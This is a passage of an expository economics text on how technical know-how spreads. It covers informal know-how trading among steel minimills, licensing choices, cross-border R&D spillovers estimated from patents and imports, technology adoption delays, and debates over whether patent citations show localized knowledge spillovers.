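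All the firms except Quanex regularly gave know-how to other firms, sometimes to direct rivals. An engineer with a problem would telephone an engineer at another firm whom he had met at a conference. The second engineer would explain what to do if the answer was useful but not vital to his own firm and the caller seemed likely to be helpful one day. Some firms trained their competitors' workers without charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The firms kept no accounts of these favours but expected them to be returned. A manager at Chaparral said that it closed its plant to companies that would not open theirs.

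The firms could have kept more of their knowledge secret. One hid a minor improvement in rolling steel for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from a shape that no other minimill could make. Its production staff then explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Von Hippel explains the trading with a model. Let R be what a piece of know-how earns a firm if its trading partner has it too, and ΔR the extra it earns if the partner does not. Two firms each start with one piece that the other lacks. If they trade, each earns 2R. If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR. If only one shares, it earns R and the other earns 2R + ΔR.

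Suppose a piece of know-how earns a firm 3 (R) even if its rival has it too, and exclusive possession adds 1 (ΔR). Each firm earns 6 if they trade and 4 if they keep quiet. If one cheats, it gets 7 and its victim gets 3, so cheating pays once, but firms that expect to deal with each other for years do better by trading. If ΔR rises to 4, each firm earns 7 by keeping quiet and 6 by trading. Trade therefore pays when R is greater than ΔR.

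That is probably the usual case, since most know-how is neither vital nor hard to work out. A manufacturer of waferboard, a material similar to plywood, had a machine that kept jamming, and learned from competitors how to control the moisture in the wood. It could have put up with the jams or paid an engineer to solve the problem. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they swapped most know-how freely, stopped when a competition for an important government contract approached, and started again once the contract had been awarded. Just before the deadline, a rival had no time to rediscover the know-how, so exclusive possession was briefly worth much more.

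All this evidence comes from interviews. Von Hippel could check who had invented what by asking several firms, but he could not check who had told whom, although managers at different firms gave detailed and very similar accounts. Trading seemed rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts and of the enzyme klenow. But a study of 102 Irish, Spanish and Mexican firms found that about 23 percent of the important information behind their most significant recent change came from personal contact with apparent competitors.

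The Cleveland ironmasters may also have traded know-how. Von Hippel suspects that they published what had lost its value and exchanged the rest privately, which would remove Allen's puzzle. Whether know-how is published or traded matters to newcomers, who could read the *Engine Reporter* in Cornwall but needed something to offer in return in the minimill industry. Outsiders may also mistake trade for leakage. Mansfield found that proprietary information soon reached other firms and suggested that it might be leaking out at its owners' expense. If the owners were getting other firms' know-how in return, they may have gained more than they lost.

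### When a leader sells and when it hoards

A firm with a valuable advance does better to license it if the income from the licence, F, plus the value of any ideas it gets in return, V, is greater than the profit it will lose to the new competitor, L.

Suppose a firm earns €100 million a year because it alone has a certain process. If it licenses the process to a competitor, its own profit falls to €60 million and the competitor makes €30 million from the process. Even if it charges the competitor the whole €30 million, the firm ends up with only €90 million, so it keeps the process to itself. If the competitor also gives it ideas worth €15 million a year, the firm ends up with €105 million and grants the license. It also grants the license if the buyer works in a market that the firm cannot reach, because then it loses nothing. Arrow noted that the owner of an idea may be worse at exploiting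 it than others, and in that case a buyer can afford to pay more than the owner loses.

Arqué Castells and Spulber studied which listed American companies exchange technology with each other in *Firm Matching in the Market for Technology*. Two companies were more likely to make a deal if their technology was similar, and less likely if they sold in the same markets.

Even so, firms in technology-based industries often license companies that will compete with them. Fosfuri and Arora, in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, explain this by dropping the assumption that only one firm has a suitable technology. If a second firm in the example has a different process that does the same job, and is ready to license it to the competitor, the leader's profit will fall to €60 million whether or not the leader sells a licence, so it may as well collect the fee. Each owner reasons in the same way,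 and together they may issue more licences than is efficient.

The owner must also decide whether to sell licences to a few buyers at a high price or to many at a low one (Sandrini, 2023). Suppose a new process would save an inefficient factory €6 on each of its 100,000 units and an efficient factory €2 on each of its 300,000. At a royalty of €6 a unit, only the inefficient factory buys, and the owner collects €600,000. At €2 both buy, and the owner collects €800,000. If the efficient factory made only 150,000 units, the lower royalty would bring in €500,000, and the owner would earn more by charging €6 and selling only to the inefficient factory. The owner's choice of price alone may therefore determine which followers an advance reaches.

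Ideas received in return are the hardest part of an exchange to value, because they may arrive years later as someone else's improvement on the original idea. Belenzon (2006), in *Knowledge Flow and Sequential Innovation*, uses patent citations to follow inventions after other firms build on them. The spread of knowledge can raise the original inventor's return if the inventor later uses those firms' improvements, but otherwise it always lowers that return.

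A firm that is far ahead of the others has little reason to trade knowledge with them, since they have little to teach it. Quanex said that one reason it didn't trade with the minimills was that it had nothing to learn from them, though some minimill managers disagreed. It also made specialty steels, and said that secrecy was normal among the firms it regarded as its real competitors. A technique that any competent engineer could work out in a month is worth little as a secret, so its owner may as well exchange it for a favour. Von Hippel would expect the owner never to trade a technique that took unusual insight or years of research.

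A leader can also sell the use of an idea but withhold the right to improve it. Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801, which gave the mines access to the best engine available. But the patent covered every engine with a separate condenser, and the partners refused to license engineers who wanted to develop the design. Local engineers who might have made a better engine could not legally build on Watt's while the patent lasted. Jonathan Hornblower, who had built an engine in 1781 that used the steam in two stages, had little success against the partners.

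## How much of a country's progress comes from abroad

Arora and colleagues could ask managers where their inventions had come from, but nobody could answer that question for a whole country, because its factories and offices use many techniques whose origins people have forgotten. Economists therefore study indirect evidence that knowledge has crossed a border, such as patents, imports and the dates when new machines came into use.

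Rich countries seem to get much of their progress from research done abroad. Eaton (1999), in *Technology and the Global Economy*, notes that France and Germany had very similar productivity, although Germany did about twice as much research relative to its size. Over the previous two decades, rich countries had also grown at similar rates, and the gaps between them had stayed roughly the same. If each had relied only on its own research, those that did the most should have grown faster than the rest.

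### Reading the flow of ideas from patents

Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum built a model to work out whose research each country was using. *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (1994), which presents the first version, assumes that every country makes its output from the same long list of inputs. Research produces ideas for improving these inputs, and each idea applies to one input, picked at random. The quality of an idea is also random, and the chance that it exceeds q is q^(−θ), so most ideas are modest and a few are very good. An idea reaches each country after a random delay, whose average depends on where the idea began and where it is going. Producers then adopt it only if it is better than the best version of that input they already have.

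Let ε be the rate at which one country's ideas reach another, so that the average delay is 1/ε years, and let g be the growth rate of the stock of ideas. In the long run,

ideas arriving each year = ideas created each year × ε / (ε + g)

The fraction is close to 1 when ideas spread quickly. It is smaller when research output grows quickly, because more of the ideas are then too recent to have arrived.

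Nobody can observe ε directly, so Eaton and Kortum infer it from where inventors apply for patents. A patent protects an invention only in the country that grants it. In the early 1990s, a foreign inventor paid about $4,800 to apply in Japan, including translation and agents' fees, and about $1,000 in France. Inventors will pay such fees only if they expect someone in that country to use the idea before a better one replaces it. They protect most inventions in only one country. If French inventors take out many patents in Japan, after allowing for the fees, the size of the Japanese market and the strength of Japanese patents, French ideas probably reach Japan fairly quickly.

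The two economists fitted the model to data from around 1988 on five countries that employed more than 80 percent of the world's research scientists and engineers. They concluded that about half of American productivity growth came from foreign technology, though the figure in their detailed breakdown is 42 percent. They published a revised version in 1999, and Keller reports its estimates. The table shows the percentage of each country's productivity growth that came from its own research, and the rest is its outside share.

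| Country | 1994 version | 1999 version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | about 60 |
| Japan | 65 | about 35 |
| Germany | 38 | 11 to 16 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 11 |
| France | 22 | 11 to 16 |

The American figure hardly changed, while the Japanese figure fell by nearly half and the European ones by more. The estimated sources of foreign ideas also changed. In the 1994 version, Germany and Japan each contributed more to the five countries' growth than the United States did, which surprised Eaton and Kortum. American researchers had more ideas, but in the fitted model an American idea took more than 300 years on average to reach Japan, while a Japanese idea took 50 years to reach the United States. With g at just under 6 percent a year, an American idea counted for about 0.04 of an idea in Japan, and a Japanese idea counted for 0.26 in the United States. In the 1999 version, the average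 delay between countries was about 11 years. According to the summary in Eaton and Kortum's published article, *International Technology Diffusion* (1999), the United States and Japan together then drove at least two-thirds of growth in each of the five countries. Research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research done at home.

These large revisions are a reason for caution. In 1994 the economists chose 17 parameter values to fit 35 observations, and the model fit productivity better than it fit patents, the data that should reveal the delays. It predicted 12,000 Japanese patent applications in the United States, when the real number was about 30,000. Keller adds that in such a large model it is hard to tell which results come from the data and which from the assumptions. Both versions agree that the three European countries got most of their growth from abroad and that the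 United States got most of its growth from its own research. Eaton and Kortum's *Trade in Ideas* (1996) extends the comparison to more rich countries and similarly finds that every country except the United States got almost all of its productivity growth from abroad.

Knowledge crossed borders much more readily than payment for it did. In the 1994 estimates, American inventors earned 98 percent of their revenue at home. Their ideas reached foreign producers late, and foreign patents gave them almost no protection. Rivals copied unpatented ideas at a rate of 22.6 percent a year and ideas patented abroad at 22.1 percent. Nearly all of what other countries learned from American research was therefore spillover, meaning they did not pay the inventors for it. The estimate leaves out what companies earn by using their own inventions in foreign factories, so it probably overstates the gap between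 knowledge and payment.

### Does the knowledge travel with the goods?

Patents suggest where ideas went but not how they got there. The obvious carrier is trade, since a country that imports a better machine gets the use of the research behind it. In *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), David Coe and Elhanan Helpman tested this on 22 mostly rich countries, with a regression that Keller sets out:

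ln(productivity) = constant + a × ln(domestic research) + b × ln(foreign research)

Both kinds of research are measured as accumulated spending, as in the studies of firms. Foreign research is the sum of the trading partners' research, with each partner weighted by its share of the country's imports. Suppose a country buys 60 percent of its imports from a partner with $500 billion of accumulated research and 40 percent from one with $100 billion. Its foreign research is then $340 billion. If the shares were reversed, it would be $260 billion. If b is 0.12, roughly what Coe and Helpman found for the smaller countries, the country is about 3 percent more productive with the first mix of imports than with the second.

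Coe and Helpman found that foreign research had a large positive effect on productivity, and later found a similar effect in 77 poorer countries. These findings are weaker evidence that trade carries knowledge than they first seemed, because Keller reran the regression in 1998 with random import shares and got coefficients about as high. The regression also explained about as much of the variation in productivity, and did so again when he dropped the shares and added up all other countries' research.

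If it makes no difference whom a country trades with, the regression cannot show that knowledge arrives with imported goods. Foreign research may still matter, since the association between other countries' research and a country's productivity still holds in this test. But that association is weaker than it looks. Research and productivity both rose steadily in most of these countries, so almost any sum of foreign research will rise alongside productivity. When Coe and Helpman allowed for a common trend over time, the estimated effect of foreign research fell by about 60 percent.

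Other economists have since found support for part of the claim. Xu and Wang counted only imports of capital goods, such as machinery, and explained about 10 percent more of the variation in productivity than Coe and Helpman had, and also more than Keller had with random shares. Lumenga-Neso, Olarreaga and Schiff also explained productivity better by allowing for knowledge that travels through a third country, as when Germany sells to Austria and Austria sells to Hungary. Sjöholm found that Swedish inventors cite more patents from the countries that Sweden imports more from. Keller concludes that imports do bring in technology, but that nobody has a firm estimate of how much. Eaton is more doubtful, because he and Kortum found trade barriers too high for the benefits to spread mainly through goods, except in some small countries very near the source. He thinks they spread mainly through the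 ideas themselves.

The evidence that firms learn from exporting is weaker. Case studies of East Asian firms describe foreign customers who demanded higher quality and explained how to achieve it. But Clerides, Lach and Tybout followed factories in Colombia, Morocco and Mexico and found that efficient factories went on to export, and that their costs did not fall afterwards. Firms seem to learn more from foreign companies that set up in their country, at least in high-technology industries. Keller and Yeaple estimated in 2003 that such companies accounted for about 11 percent of productivity growth in American manufacturing. The effect was only a seventh as large when they used the cruder method of most earlier studies, which assigned all of a company's workers to its main industry.

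### Large and small countries

Keller estimates in his review that most countries get 90 percent or more of their productivity growth from abroad. This figure is partly an extrapolation, because only about two dozen countries report much research spending, and the official definition covers mainly the search for new technology, not what firms spend on imitating and adopting it. For poor countries, he relies on the pattern among rich ones, where smaller countries get a larger share from abroad. In nine countries smaller than the United Kingdom, he estimated that domestic research accounted for about 10 percent of productivity growth.

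The share of a country's progress that comes from abroad depends heavily on the country's size. A country that did all the world's research would get none of its progress from abroad, and one that did a thousandth of it would probably get nearly all of its progress from abroad, even if its laboratories were excellent. Keller therefore compared the share of each country's growth that came from its own research with its share of the combined output of eight rich countries. The United States produced 48 percent of that output and got about 60 percent of its growth from its own research, a ratio of about 1.2. The Netherlands produced 2.2 percent and got about 4.7 percent from its own research, a ratio of more than 2. Relative to its size, the Netherlands relied more on its own research than the United States did, although about 95 percent of its growth came from outside.

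The methods give very different answers for the larger countries. Coe and Helpman's coefficients for the seven largest rich economies are 0.23 for domestic research and 0.06 for foreign research, so foreign research provides only 21 percent of the combined effect. For Germany, France and the United Kingdom, Eaton and Kortum's 1999 figures imply an outside share of 84 percent or more. Different growth rates for the two kinds of research cannot explain the gap, because foreign research would have to grow about 20 times as fast as domestic research to raise the outside share from 21 to 84 percent.

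The estimates differ mostly because of what each method leaves out. In the regression, foreign research accounts only for changes in productivity that follow a trade-weighted sum, and Keller's random shares suggest that this sum is a poor measure of what a country learns. The patent model attributes all growth in the five countries to research done in one of them, leaving nothing for better management or education. The true outside share for a large European economy could lie anywhere between the two estimates. For small countries, both methods put the outside share above half, since Coe and Helpman's coefficients there are 0.08 for domestic research and 0.12 for foreign research.

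### How long a technology takes to arrive

A country can get a large share of its progress from abroad and still be behind, since the ideas it receives may be decades old. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and finds that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was shorter for newer technologies and varied widely between countries.

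Records of the first telephone or tractor in each country are often missing, so economists infer when the technology arrived from how its use grew afterwards. Use of a new technology tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly. A curve that is still steep in 1950 therefore suggests a later arrival than one that has already flattened. The height of the curve shows how intensively a country uses the technology, which can differ even between countries that adopted it at the same time. Two countries may get the telephone in the same year, for example, and one may still install ten times as many per person. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) uses the height of these curves to estimate intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

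Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added digital technologies and renewable energy to these measurements, for a total of 31 technologies. The average delay was 41 years. It fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, and it fell most in developing countries. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, finds that advanced economies used to adopt new technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average, and that this lead has shrunk for nearly all newer technologies.

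The fall in adoption delays is probably real, but the figure of 15 years may exaggerate it. By 2026, the longest observable delay for a technology invented in 2005 is 21 years, so the data don't yet include the slowest adopters of recent inventions. Digital services also spread over networks and phones that people already had, while electricity and cars could spread only as power lines and roads were built.

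Intensity of use has not improved nearly as much. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. The gap widened over time for older technologies, and they see signs of it closing only for technologies invented since 2000.

### Five centuries of innovations

Data on patents and research budgets cover too short a period to show whether the same countries always lead. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 technological innovations up to 1999 from the English Wikipedia, with the date and country of each. The list includes Newcomen's engine of 1712, the telephone, the car and the microprocessor.

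Innovation is far more concentrated than people or production. At any time over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's population have accounted for half of its innovations. Most rich countries, like poor ones, invent little. Australia, Canada, Austria, Belgium and Spain have always produced few innovations per person and still became prosperous. Japan after the Second World War, and later China, grew very fast with modest innovation of their own.

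The main source of innovation shifts slowly from place to place. East Asia led after the Greek and Roman period, and Europe took over from the Scientific Revolution. The United States rose through the nineteenth century and was the largest source by the early twentieth. Britain kept producing innovations after its industrial revolution, but the number per person stopped growing, without any obvious decline in its institutions. The same happened in Germany after the 1930s.

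A country's income per person grows faster after a decade in which it innovated more, and also after one in which the world's leading innovator did. After accounting for each country's income and recent growth, Buera and colleagues find that the effect of the leader's innovation is much stronger within a field of technology than across fields. If the leader's innovations merely coincided with good times everywhere, the field should matter less. This supports the view that other countries pick up usable techniques from the leader, although a worldwide boom in one industry could produce some of the same pattern.

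Counts based on Wikipedia probably make innovation look more concentrated than it was, because its editors write about inventions that became famous. The many small changes that doubled the fuel efficiency of Cornish engines would hardly appear in it. A bias towards English-speaking countries seems less of a problem, since Britain has about as many innovations per patent as France, Germany and Italy. Patent law is unlikely to be the main cause of the concentration, which is just as visible in mathematics, where theorems can't be patented.

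### Why leaders are caught and income gaps remain

In Eaton and Kortum's model, less productive countries benefit more from new ideas, which limits how far the leader can get ahead. Producers adopt an idea only if it beats what they have, and more ideas do in a less productive country. With θ at 1.6, the 1994 estimate, a given idea is about three times (2^1.6) as likely to be worth adopting in a country with half the leader's productivity. As a follower drops behind, it gains more from each batch of ideas that reaches it, until it grows as fast as the leader and the gap stops widening.

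After 1945, Germany, France and Japan grew very fast and then slowed down, while growth in Britain and the United States stayed fairly constant. Eaton and Kortum, in *Engines of Growth* (1997), reproduced this pattern by assuming that the first three countries had begun in 1950 with a large stock of foreign ideas still to adopt. They had to assume the size of that stock, so their result shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't prove it.

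A country that leads in research still follows others in many fields. If the United States gets about 40 percent of its growth from abroad, it would lose part of the source of that growth by leaving the other research countries behind. In 1994, Eaton and Kortum considered an extreme case in which almost no ideas passed between the United States and the other four countries. In that case, American productivity ended up at about a sixteenth of Germany's. But in the long run the United States grew as fast as the others, at 3.3 percent a year, because the few ideas that did arrive were so far ahead of its own.

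Two countries can therefore grow at the same rate while one is sixteen times as productive as the other. The speed at which ideas arrive determines the size of the gap, and it matters more when the leaders advance faster. Suppose a country reaches each level of productivity 45 years after the leader. If the leader's productivity grows by 0.2 percent a year, the leader is 9 percent more productive. At 2 percent a year, it is 2.4 times as productive. According to Buera and colleagues, income gaps between countries widened after the industrial revolution because innovation sped up and knowledge did not spread fast enough to keep pace.

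Delay alone cannot explain income differences of more than tenfold. Poor countries also make less intensive use of the technologies they have. When Buera and colleagues fitted their model to 63 countries, barriers to adopting foreign technology explained nearly nine-tenths of the variation in output per person by 1900. But they inferred the barriers from data on output, population and innovation, so a "barrier" may include anything that keeps a country poor, from bad roads to civil war.

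Buera and colleagues also estimate barriers to using foreign ideas in research, which tend to be higher than the barriers to using them in production. By the twentieth century, the research barriers explained about half of the differences between countries in innovation. A country can therefore stay close to the leader in production while remaining far behind in innovation. The researchers credit Britain and the United States becoming leaders mainly to more productive research at home, and less to their unusually good access to foreign ideas.

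## Whether knowledge stays near the place it was made

Most innovations come from a few countries, and within those countries researchers cluster in a few cities. This may be partly because new knowledge reaches people nearby first, as Marshall believed it did in manufacturing towns. In 1991 the economist Paul Krugman doubted that anyone could test this, because knowledge flows "leave no paper trail" (quoted in UCLA Anderson Review). Two years later, Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson replied that some do, because patents cite earlier patents.

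### Comparing citations with a control group

A citation is a rough sign that one inventor knew of another's work. But a patent may get many citations from its own city because many people in its field work there. Suppose 30 percent of American research on camera lenses takes place in one city. About 30 percent of the citations to a lens patent from that city will come from the same city, even if distance doesn't affect who learns what.

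*Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1993) matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a control patent, which was in the same technology class and had an application date within a month of the citing patent's, but did not cite the original. It then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the original. The difference between the two rates measures how localized knowledge is, meaning how much more people near its source use it than the location of the field would predict. The paper also made the comparison without citations by the original patent's owner, because a firm that builds on its own work is not using outside knowledge.

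The sample contained about 950 patents from 1975 and 1,450 from 1980, which had received roughly 10,000 citations by the end of 1989. When citations by a patent's own owner were left out, patents that cited the 1980 group were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the patent they cited, and about twice as likely to come from the same state. The effect was strongest in the early years after a patent and faded slowly.

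Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, repeated the test with far more patents. They took all the relevant American patents of 1976 and followed the citations to them for ten years. Of the citing patents, 8.1 percent came from the same metropolitan area as the original, compared with 3.5 percent of the controls. The rates were 9.6 and 4.7 percent for the same state, and 66.4 and 57.8 percent for the United States.

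### How closely the controls should match

Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005, in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, that this way of choosing controls can produce an effect where there is none, because technology classes are broad. A single class might cover all kinds of pumps, with most heart pumps coming from Minneapolis and most oil-well pumps from Houston. A heart-pump patent from Minneapolis will get many citations from Minneapolis, but a control picked at random from the class may well be for an oil-well pump from Houston. The test will then show local learning, even though the citations only reflect where people design heart pumps.

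Thompson and Fox-Kean instead took their controls from subclasses, of which the American patent system had roughly 150,000. In the strictest version, a control also had to share a subclass with the original patent. The effect then disappeared for states and metropolitan areas, but most of it remained at national borders.

Kwon and colleagues ran both versions for patents from four different years. The table shows the percentage of patents that came from the same metropolitan area as the original.

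| Year of original patent | Citing patents | Controls from same class | Strictest controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 1986 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 1996 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 2006 | 14.1 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

For 1976, the strictest controls reduce the effect from 4.6 percentage points to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Thompson and Fox-Kean were therefore right that the result for the 1970s depends on the controls. From 1986 on, the effect remains even under the strictest controls, and it grows from 2.8 points to 4.7. California accounts for much of the growth, but the effect in 2006 is still 2.3 points when California is excluded.

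Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) answered the objection in a comment with the same title. They saw no systematic evidence that patents in the same subclass are closer in technology than patents in the same class. The patent office keeps redrawing its subclasses to help examiners search fast-changing fields. Henderson and her coauthors also thought the samples were too small, and Thompson and Fox-Kean had found only 2,122 controls for their main result.

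Even in a large sample, Kwon and colleagues found no control that met the strictest standard for 67 percent of the 1976 citations. They compared the share of all citing patents that came from the original patent's city with the same share among the controls, which covered only a third of the citing patents. If close matches are easiest to find in tightly clustered fields, those controls will come from the original's city unusually often, and the test will understate local learning.

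Strict matching may also remove part of the effect economists want to measure. If engineers in Minneapolis took up heart pumps because they heard about them from neighbours, local learning created the cluster. Using a control from the same narrow field removes the effect of that learning from the estimate, along with the effect of everything else that brought the engineers together.

Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2013), in *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, found a different fault in both sides' methods. Counting matches by state or city treats New Haven, about 200 km from Boston, as no closer to it than Los Angeles. They instead measured the distances between inventors' home towns, using almost 650,000 citing patents. For each technology class, they compared the actual distances with those in 1,000 simulations that replaced citing patents at random with their controls.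 They called a class localized if its citations were more frequent at some distance than chance would explain.

Murata and colleagues found localization in more than 70 percent of 384 technology classes when the controls came from the same class, and in about a third of 360 when they came from the same subclass. The test wrongly finds localization about 5 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce around 18 localized classes in the subclass comparison, where they found more than 100. In most of the localized classes, the clustering appeared within 200 km.

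But in more than a tenth of the classes, citations came from unusually far away. An average across all fields mixes these classes with those whose citations came from nearby, which helps explain why Thompson and Fox-Kean found no localization within the United States. When Murata and colleagues applied the older state-by-state count to each class separately, it missed about 60 percent of the classes that their own test identified.

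They also calculated how poor the controls would have to be to overturn the result. More than half of the classes would remain localized even if hidden differences between citing patents and controls changed the odds of a citation by a factor of 25. The lower figure of a third depends on the extreme assumption that patents sharing a class but not a subclass are useless as controls. Localization within the United States therefore seems real in many fields, but not all.

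### Whether a citation shows learning

Even with better controls, citations may not show what inventors learned, because patent examiners add some of them, sometimes to work the inventor had never heard of. Thompson (2006) compared inventors' and examiners' citations within the same patent, which makes a control patent unnecessary. Inventors' citations were 20 percent more likely than examiners' to point to a patent from the same country. For American inventors, they were also 25 percent more likely to point to one from the same state or metropolitan area. The difference within the United States shrank as the cited patents got older, while the difference between countries lasted. Examiners have no reason to favour work done near the inventor, so this is fairly good evidence that inventors know more about work done nearby.

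Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, are more sceptical. They studied citations in which the citing invention came before the one it cites, so the citation is unlikely to reflect learning. These citations also cluster geographically, so something other than learning must make citations between nearby inventors more likely. The economists accept that knowledge may well spread locally, but doubt that patent citations can show it.

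### Twin inventions and chance meetings

Some inventors reach the same result at nearly the same time without citing each other. American law used to give a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applications claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected the interferences that ended between 1998 and 2014.

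*The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* starts from the idea that people who independently invent the same thing have probably drawn on the same knowledge. If knowledge spreads locally, such people should often live near each other. They turned out to be neighbours 1.4 to 4 times as often as comparable pairs of other inventors. They were also more geographically concentrated than inventors linked by a citation. This would make sense if patents cite mostly what people can read, while neighbours also share tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has fully written down.

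The matched pairs may have the same weakness as the control patents, since no matching is perfect. Two inventors in one city may also have served the same customer, who asked both for the same thing. But the result matters for secrecy because, if the people most likely to rediscover a finding live nearby, hiding it will delay a rival across town less than one across the country.

None of these studies observed anyone passing on knowledge. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) came closer in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, using location data from smartphones in Silicon Valley (425,000 of them, according to UCLA Anderson Review). They counted a meeting when phones belonging to workers from two different workplaces were in the same spot at the same time, then looked at whether firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more.

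Firms arrange meetings with people they already want to learn from, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The economists needed meetings that happened for other reasons, so they looked at the firms next door. Suppose a chip designer is next door to an accountant, and a software company across the road is next door to a dentist. If the accountant's staff often run into the dentist's staff, perhaps because they all use the same café, then the chip designers probably run into the programmers there too. The accountants and dentists have no interest in chips, so the economists can use their meetings to estimate how often people from the two places meet by chance.

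Using only this part of the variation, Atkin and colleagues still found that meetings had substantial benefits. According to the summary in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, firms whose workers met later cited each other's patents significantly more. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a map of citations, although it still uses citations to measure what the firms learned. It also comes from one unusually dense district, where a useful stranger is more likely to be nearby than elsewhere.

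### How quickly the benefit falls with distance

Economists can study how knowledge spreads between countries by looking at productivity instead of patents. Keller (2002), in *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion*, used data from 1970 to 1995 on countries that did most of the world's research. He estimated how much each country's productivity gained from research abroad, allowing the gain to shrink with distance. The estimated gain fell by half over about 1,200 km.

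If the effect keeps halving every 1,200 km, a quarter is left at 2,400 km and only 4 percent at 5,570 km, the distance from New York to London. That is hard to reconcile with Eaton and Kortum's 1999 estimate that foreign research was about two-thirds as potent as research at home, so the rule probably should not be applied across an ocean. Distance also has only a modest total effect on productivity. In an earlier version of the study, Keller (2000) found that a country 10 percent farther from a major source of technology, such as the United States, was on average 0.15 percent less productive. At that rate, a country twice as far away would be only about 1 percent less productive.

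Distance itself may matter little. In *The Geography and Channels of Diffusion at the World's Technology Frontier*, Keller (2001) estimated that trade explained most of the differences in how much technology passed between pairs of countries, while foreign investment and language skills each explained about 15 percent. Together the three accounted for almost all of the effect of distance, which suggests that a remote country can receive foreign technology well if it trades with the technological leaders, hosts their companies and speaks their language.

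Keller also found that knowledge became more global over the period, and that the decline with distance weakened by 20 percent. But Kwon and colleagues found that citations became more localized, both within the United States and at its border. The two studies cover different but overlapping periods, so timing cannot fully explain the disagreement. Their methods also measure different things, since a country may become more productive by importing better machines without its inventors learning enough to patent improvements. Kwon and colleagues were surprised by their result because anyone can now read a new patent online the day it appears. They leave the cause open, but suggest that a few large firms may produce more of the patents, or that firms increasingly use patents to block competitors.

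### Losing a neighbour and losing a collaborator

People who work near each other often work on the same problems, so it is hard to tell whether physical proximity or a shared research topic matters. Two studies separated these effects by following scientists who had suddenly lost a colleague.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After a star died, co-authors published 5 to 8 percent less, adjusted for quality, and did not recover. The loss depended mainly on how close a co-author's research was to the star's, and much less on whether the two had worked in the same place. The economists concluded that the star's influence had extended across a field of ideas, regardless of where its members lived.

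Fabian Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, studied the 1933 dismissals, when the new Nazi government removed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost nobody, while mathematics at Göttingen lost more than half its staff. Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained and found that those whose departments had lost many colleagues, even very good ones, did not become measurably less productive than the rest. But in an earlier version of the study, he found that scientists who lost a co-author of average quality became about an eighth less productive in physics and a sixth less productive in chemistry.

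Co-authors also do part of the work, so these losses include labour as well as knowledge. This is less of a problem for the finding that the star's field mattered more than the star's location, because every co-author in that study had lost a collaborator. But departments did matter to beginners in a separate study of the same dismissals. Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics had less successful careers if their department had lost its best professors.

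These results seem to conflict with the evidence from Silicon Valley because established scientists are a special case. They publish what they find, know who else works on their problem, and can write to those people. A company engineer may not know that someone nearby has solved the same problem, and company secrecy leaves much of the answer unpublished. Chance meetings should therefore matter more in industry than in university science, and more for students than for their professors.

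### A head start for the neighbours

Even localized knowledge is mostly used elsewhere. Of the patents that cited the 2006 group, 86 percent came from outside the cited patent's metropolitan area and 22 percent from outside the United States. Measured against the strictest controls, the local effect is fewer than 5 in every 100 citing patents. These figures cover only about ten years, and the effect within a country tends to fade as a patent ages. Being close to the source therefore improves the chance of using new knowledge early, but others can still use it later.

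Knowledge that stays local still leaves the group that produced it. The tests exclude citations by a patent's own owner, which made up about 16 percent of all citations for the 2006 patents, so every citation they count comes from another organisation. When a discovery spreads unusually fast around its home city, the discoverer's neighbours benefit first, and they may include its closest competitors. A firm could lengthen its time lead over them by moving away, but it would then hear less about their discoveries.

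## What it takes to copy an advance

People close to a discovery tend to hear of it first, but they may still be unable to use it. A group copying an advance has to learn that it is possible, find out how it works, acquire the skills and equipment, and get its own version running. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found that they could get stuck at nearly every step.

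### Learning that it can be done

In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted more powerful gas lasers, which meant running them at higher pressure. But an electric current through dense gas tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly, and no laboratory had reported a laser that worked much above half an atmosphere. Then, early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls Origin announced one that worked at atmospheric pressure by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric".

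Origin got the laser working in early 1968 but kept it secret for two years. Its builders had gone ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. Physicists who believed such assurances had no reason to try until the announcement, which showed that the laser worked but did not reveal its design. Most British scientists heard the news from a short note in the magazine *New Scientist*. But even a plain announcement can be overlooked. A journal had rejected Origin's first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting.

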